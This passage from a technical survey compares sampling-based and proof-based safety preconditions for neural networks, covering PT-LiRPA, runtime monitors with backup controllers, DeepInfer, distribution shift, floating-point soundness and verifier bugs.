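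A linear bound still holds at any input for which every neuron stays within its sampled range. Wilks's formula limits how often one neuron leaves its range, but the failures of different neurons can add up. If each of 500 ranges fails on 0.1% of the inputs, and no two fail on the same input, at least one neuron leaves its range on half of the region. One remedy would be to widen all the ranges slightly, keep them fixed and draw 299 new inputs. If no neuron leaves its range on any of them, we have 95% confidence that the linear bounds hold for at least 99% of the region.

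The bounds that Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli derive from extreme value theory do not remove this risk completely. Such results usually assume something about how values are distributed near the extreme, so a rare and isolated violation is the hardest case for them.

Tests of PT-LiRPA on digit images and small photographs measured the largest radius within which it could certify a network's answer. At a confidence of at least 99%, this radius was up to 3.62 times as large as the one from sound verifiers, though PT-LiRPA's guarantee is weaker. The radius was also up to 3.31 times as large as with PROVEN and up to 2.26 times as large as with randomised smoothing, two earlier probabilistic methods. PT-LiRPA also answered some VNN-COMP questions that sound verifiers had left open.

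PT-LiRPA does not search for regions either, but its sampled ranges could enlarge the polytopes that PREMAP builds from the same kind of linear bounds. The resulting precondition would be statistical instead of proven.

### Proven bounds on the probability of safety

Some methods calculate a range for the probability that a random input is safe. Whether sampling error affects this range depends on how the method uses samples.

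The method of Li, Chen and colleagues uses samples only to decide where to divide the input space. It keeps samples whose outputs lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and builds a tree that places cuts near that boundary. CROWN then tries to prove that each resulting box, or "hull", is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For inputs with a known normal distribution, a standard formula gives each box's probability. An unlucky sample can widen the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety, but it cannot make either bound wrong.

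On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the two bounds ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier method for ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points and took 145 to 747 seconds. A basic branch-and-bound method reached the two-hour limit on all nine.

The gaps were mostly wider for a rocket landing controller than for ACAS Xu. The controller has nine inputs instead of five, but only 100 hidden neurons, a third as many. Its gaps ranged from 8 to 65 points, although its runs were shorter and ignored regions with a probability below 10^−3, compared with 10^−5 for ACAS Xu. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

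Probability boxes, or p-boxes, help when we do not know the exact distribution of the inputs. A p-box gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that an input falls below each value. For example, we might know only that the probability of a speed below 800 is between 30% and 40%. One method of using p-boxes passes sets of values through the network, as in interval propagation. The resulting bounds on the probability of safety are guaranteed and free of sampling error, but they can be loose.

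Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, pass individual points through the network instead. The points have to cover the input p-boxes densely. Gaps between them introduce a sampling error, which the method bounds. They tested the method on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. A grid with ten points per input needs 100,000 points there, and each further input multiplies that number by ten.

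### Using the network's structure to beat sampling

Very rare violations are difficult for all sampling methods. To show with 95% confidence that a violation rate is at most 10^−18, the zero-failure test needs about 3 × 10^18 samples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to prevent AI systems from pursuing harmful goals, is trying to estimate such probabilities by analysing the network's structure. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (*Competing with sampling*, 2025) want to train AI models to avoid catastrophic outputs, which may be too rare for random samples to find.

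Their example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent, which has to be established by analyzing the network because samples alone cannot establish it. Suppose all three conditions hold on the same one in ten million inputs and never otherwise. Three million samples would have about a three in four chance of missing all of these inputs, but the probability of a catastrophe would be 10^−7 instead of 10^−18 or less.

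Neyman and colleagues want an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from a formal explanation of the network's structure. They do not expect people to do this analysis by reading the network, and the explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand. In the most general case, they hope only to match the accuracy of sampling, but they expect to do much better on trained networks in practice. They report progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers.

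## When can a sampled precondition be relied on in a safety-critical system?

A sampled precondition can be enough when occasional violations are tolerable and the samples resemble the inputs the system will receive. It is not enough on its own when someone may choose inputs to cause a failure, or when one violation in a billion inputs is too many. A proof still holds in those cases, but only for the network as the verifier models it.

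### A monitor with a backup controller

When a network controls a machine, a monitor can check whether each input lies in one of the precondition's boxes before the network acts. If it does, the network keeps control. Otherwise, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers already trust. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. The safety argument then relies on the network only for inputs inside the boxes, but the backup controller has to handle all other inputs.

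Every safe input outside the boxes causes a false alarm. If all safe inputs are equally likely in use, the share that causes false alarms is 1 minus the coverage. For the two-input network, that is 36% with the single square up to 0.75 and 7% with the staircase of three boxes. At one input per second, 99% coverage means about 36 false alarms per hour. False alarms are a problem because the backup usually performs worse than the network and operators may switch off a monitor that interrupts too often.

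Sampling can reduce false alarms by raising coverage. On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe's boxes left out less than half as many safe inputs as PREMAP's polytopes, but they contained a few violations.

Many properties allow a simpler monitor. If the property concerns only the network's output, we can run the network and check the output before acting on it. This catches every violation and causes no false alarms. For example, to stop a network from advising a weak left turn, the monitor only has to check the advisory.

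A precondition is more useful when we need to know in advance where the network is safe, for instance to plan a route that avoids handovers or to estimate how often the backup will take over. It also helps when sensors are inaccurate. If readings can be off by 0.05, the monitor can check whether the boxes contain every input within 0.05 of the reading, whereas running the network once tests only one input.

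### DeepInfer's data preconditions

The preconditions discussed so far concern what the network outputs, not whether the output is correct. For example, the parking network can satisfy "the answer is lot 1" for a car in lot 2. DeepInfer, a tool from *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, estimates whether a prediction is correct.

DeepInfer starts with a condition on the output, such as "at least 0.95", and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it inverts the activation function and the weights to turn a condition on the layer's output into a condition on its input. The weights usually have no exact inverse, so DeepInfer uses a least-squares solution. The final result is a threshold for each input feature.

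DeepInfer then counts how often validation data break each feature's threshold and uses the average count as a cut-off. For new data, it compares each feature's count with this cut-off and labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Inputs that meet the thresholds are not necessarily safe, even though the method borrows Dijkstra's term "weakest precondition". Suppose a single layer computes x1 − x2 and must output at least 1. The least-squares solution of x1 − x2 = 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which gives the thresholds x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ −0.5. The input (1, 2) meets both thresholds but produces −1, which violates the output condition, while (1, −1) fails the second threshold but produces 2, which satisfies the condition.

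DeepInfer's developers tested it on 29 networks with 23 to 2,949 neurons, using data on diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit applications. For the more accurate networks, they report an average recall of 0.98, compared with 0.59 for an earlier tool, SelfChecker. Recall is the share of correct predictions that the tool accepts. They also report F1 scores of 0.84 for DeepInfer and 0.52 for SelfChecker. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of accepted predictions that are correct.

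A tool can score well on both measures while accepting most wrong predictions, which is the dangerous error for a monitor. On 24 of the 29 networks, DeepInfer accepted at least 83% of the wrong predictions. On one diabetes network, it accepted 33 of the 34 wrong predictions, and accepting all 153 predictions would have given almost exactly the same F1 score. The published figures also conflict. For a different diabetes network, one table lists 37 accepted predictions and another lists all 153.

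The DeepInfer paper also reports a correlation of 0.88 between the number of broken thresholds and the number of wrong predictions. But both numbers grow with the size of the test set, which ranged from 153 to 2,116 cases, so the correlation could be high even if broken thresholds did not help to identify which predictions were wrong. DeepInfer provides neither a limit on the error rate nor a confidence level, so a monitor could use it as a warning signal but not as a guarantee.

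### Inputs that differ from the samples

The limit on a sampled precondition's violation rate applies to the distribution of the samples, which may differ from that of the inputs in use. Suppose violations make up at most a fraction ε of a box under uniform sampling. If inputs in use are nowhere more than c times as dense as the samples, they fall in the violating part at most c times as often, so their violation rate is at most cε.

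In the two-input box up to 0.8, 0.78% of the area violates the property. If the inputs in use are spread evenly over the square from 0.6 to 0.8, they are 16 times as dense there as uniform samples from the whole box. The certified limit of 1% then becomes 16% for these inputs, and their actual violation rate is 12.5%.

The factor c can grow quickly with the number of inputs. If each input in use stays within a tenth of its range, c is at least 100 for two inputs and 100,000 for five. To keep the violation rate in use below 1% with five inputs, the test then needs ε = 10^−7 and about 30 million samples. If we cannot put any limit on c, the test gives no guarantee about the violation rate in use, because every input in use could fall in the violating part.

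We can avoid estimating c by testing on inputs from real operation. The zero-failure test works for any distribution, so if 299 independent operational inputs all satisfy the property, we have 95% confidence that at most 1% of operational inputs violate it. But 299 consecutive readings from one flight are not independent, because each is very similar to the last.

The result may also become invalid when conditions change. If no set of inputs becomes more than two percentage points more likely, the violation rate can rise by at most two points. Such a limit is hard to establish in advance for a new airport or a worn sensor. A controller's actions also affect its future inputs, so retraining it can change the input distribution even if its surroundings stay the same.

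### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a box has 20 inputs, and the network fails only in the corner where every input is in the upper half of its range. The corner is half as wide as the box in every direction, but it fills only 1/2^20 of the volume, or about one millionth. A test with 299 random samples misses it 99.97% of the time, and a test with a million samples still misses it 39% of the time. An adversary only has to raise all 20 inputs above the halfway point, and may be able to use the network's gradient to find that direction.

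A certificate that limits violations to 1% is correct in this example, but it gives no protection against the attacker. Adding simulated attacks to the test would find many violations that random samples miss, but a failed attack does not prove that there are none. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else.

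### One failure in a billion

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability of about 10^−9 or less per flight hour. This target applies to aircraft systems, and a wrong output from one network may not cause a catastrophe. But it indicates how low a violation rate a safety argument may need.

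The table shows how many samples the zero-failure test needs at 95% confidence. It assumes a 13,000-parameter network, like those in ACAS Xu, that receives one input per second in use. The times are for a graphics card that performs 10 trillion multiplications per second.

| Target | Limit on the violation rate in the test | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 per input | 10^−9 | 3 billion | 4 seconds |
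| 10^−9 per hour | 2.8 × 10^−13 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 4 hours |
| 10^−9 per hour, with c = 100,000 | 2.8 × 10^−18 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 44 years |

Three billion samples are therefore manageable for a small network if simulated inputs are good enough. The hourly target is harder to meet because an hour contains 3,600 inputs, and a mismatch between the samples and real inputs multiplies the work again. Collecting the evidence from real flights would take far longer, about 3 billion flight hours without a failure.

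A 5% chance of a false certificate also seems high compared with a target of one in a billion. Reducing that chance to 10^−9 takes only about seven times as many samples. For networks as small as ACAS Xu's, though, the best verifiers settled every competition question within two minutes, and a proof rules out even the rarest violations.

### What a proof assumes

A proof covers only the stated property and input domain. Even if we prove that a network never advises a weak left turn in some region, the advisory it gives instead may still be dangerous. A faulty sensor can also report an input inside the region when the aircraft is outside it.

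Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In a deployed network, rounding can make the result depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact network without being sound for the deployed one.

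How much this matters depends on the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that bounds how fast a classifier's scores can change. It certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than the scores could change within the chosen radius. The certifier has a formal soundness proof and calculates without rounding, but the proof assumes that the network also calculates without rounding.

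On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii up to about 2 × 10^−6. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no counterexample for any certified test image. Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. This reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certified test images had counterexamples within the standard radius. For an untampered network, rounding is mainly a concern where the output is very close to the limit.

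Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the scores and require a correspondingly larger lead. This stricter test rejected every false certificate the search had found, and it rejected few valid ones except on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

We can leave a similar margin in a precondition. For the two-input network, requiring f ≥ 0.01 instead of f ≥ 0 shrinks the best square from 0.75 to 0.745 and reduces its coverage from 64.3% to 63.4%. The proof then covers the deployed network as long as rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01.

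Sampling has an advantage here because it can test the deployed program itself. If the test uses the same software and hardware as the real system, the results include the effects of rounding and coding errors. The test can still miss an error that affects very few inputs.

Software verifiers can prove properties of the program code, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the function x/(|x| + 1), which should never decrease as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but slightly less at x = 15.000003. They tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong.

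### Checking the verifier

Verifiers designed for neural networks also have bugs. In the 2023 verification competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues recount that these results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' results would not have exposed the error.

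Planting counterexamples exposes verifier errors, because a tool that claims to prove a property with a planted counterexample must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. PreBoxes relies on α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that verifier could put an unsafe box into a supposedly proven precondition.

The competition has since adopted a version of the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that every problem in that version has a counterexample, so a claim of safety probably indicates a bug. Ladner and colleagues list results for a 2026 edition. Passing the benchmark is good evidence for a verifier, but it cannot rule out remaining bugs.

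Some researchers instead check the mathematics behind the verifier. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProveSound, which takes a short description of a bounding method such as DeepPoly. It then checks automatically whether the method's rules always give valid bounds, whatever the network's architecture. This can replace long handwritten proofs, but it does not check the separate program that runs the method.

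A verifier can also produce a proof for each answer, which a much simpler program can check. We can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proving that no violation exists takes more work. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits. Each leaf contains coefficients for combining the linear constraints into a contradiction.

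For the two-input network, suppose we want to prove that the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.7 is safe. The tree has two leaves.

- If the ReLU is inactive, f = 0.5, so there is no violation.
- If the ReLU is active, a violation needs x1 + x2 > 1.5. Adding the constraints x1 ≤ 0.7 and x2 ≤ 0.7 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4, a contradiction.

The checker only has to confirm that the leaves cover all the cases and that the arithmetic in each leaf is correct. The check does not depend on the correctness of the search that produced the tree.

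These proofs can be very large because they record every split. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, also point out that verifiers have to turn off some optimisations to produce proofs. They propose proving the property for a smaller network and separately proving that its possible outputs include those of the original. They left implementing and evaluating this idea for later work.

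### Sampling during training, proof at the end

Sampling and proof can also work together. PreBoxes, for example, uses samples to propose boxes and a verifier to accept or reject them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* combines sampling and proof in a similar way during training. It aims to train a network V such that, in the region of states where V ≤ 0, a backup controller can keep a machine safe indefinitely. Every state in the region must satisfy the safety constraint, and the backup controller's next action must keep the machine inside the region.

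An earlier method trained V on individual violations of these two conditions, which it found with a gradient-based attack. The new method uses randomised decision trees, as RF-ProVe does, to find boxes that cover most of the violations. It draws points from the boxes, keeps those that are violations and trains V on them. When it finds no more violations, an exact verifier checks the whole domain. A poor set of boxes can slow training or leave a smaller region, but cannot make the verifier accept an unsafe region.

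The next table compares the two methods over three runs each. Coverage here is the share of truly safe states that lie in the certified region.

| Task | Coverage with attacks | Time | Coverage with boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Cart and pole | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |
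| Model racing car | None | Over 9,000 s | 61.6% | 1,729 s |

The boxes made training faster on every task, but they substantially increased coverage only on the robot arm and the racing car. On the cart and pole, the violations have curved boundaries that boxes fit poorly. The certificates were also small, with two layers of 32 neurons in the main tests, which kept the final proof manageable.

The researchers then used the racing car's certificate as a monitor. Before each action, the monitor predicts the next state and switches to the backup controller if the car would leave the certified region. In a simulation with obstacles, the normal controller crashed in all five runs and the backup alone crashed in four. With the monitor, the car completed all five runs without a collision, but the monitor intervened 58% of the time on average. Five runs without a collision only show, at 95% confidence,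 that the collision rate is below 45%.

The proof gives a stronger guarantee, but it assumes that the model of the car's motion under the backup controller is exact. The simulation added a steering delay and disturbances, and the car braked whenever its predicted state left the certified region. The proof did not include this braking. The researchers suggest verifying the region with an extra margin to allow for errors in the model.
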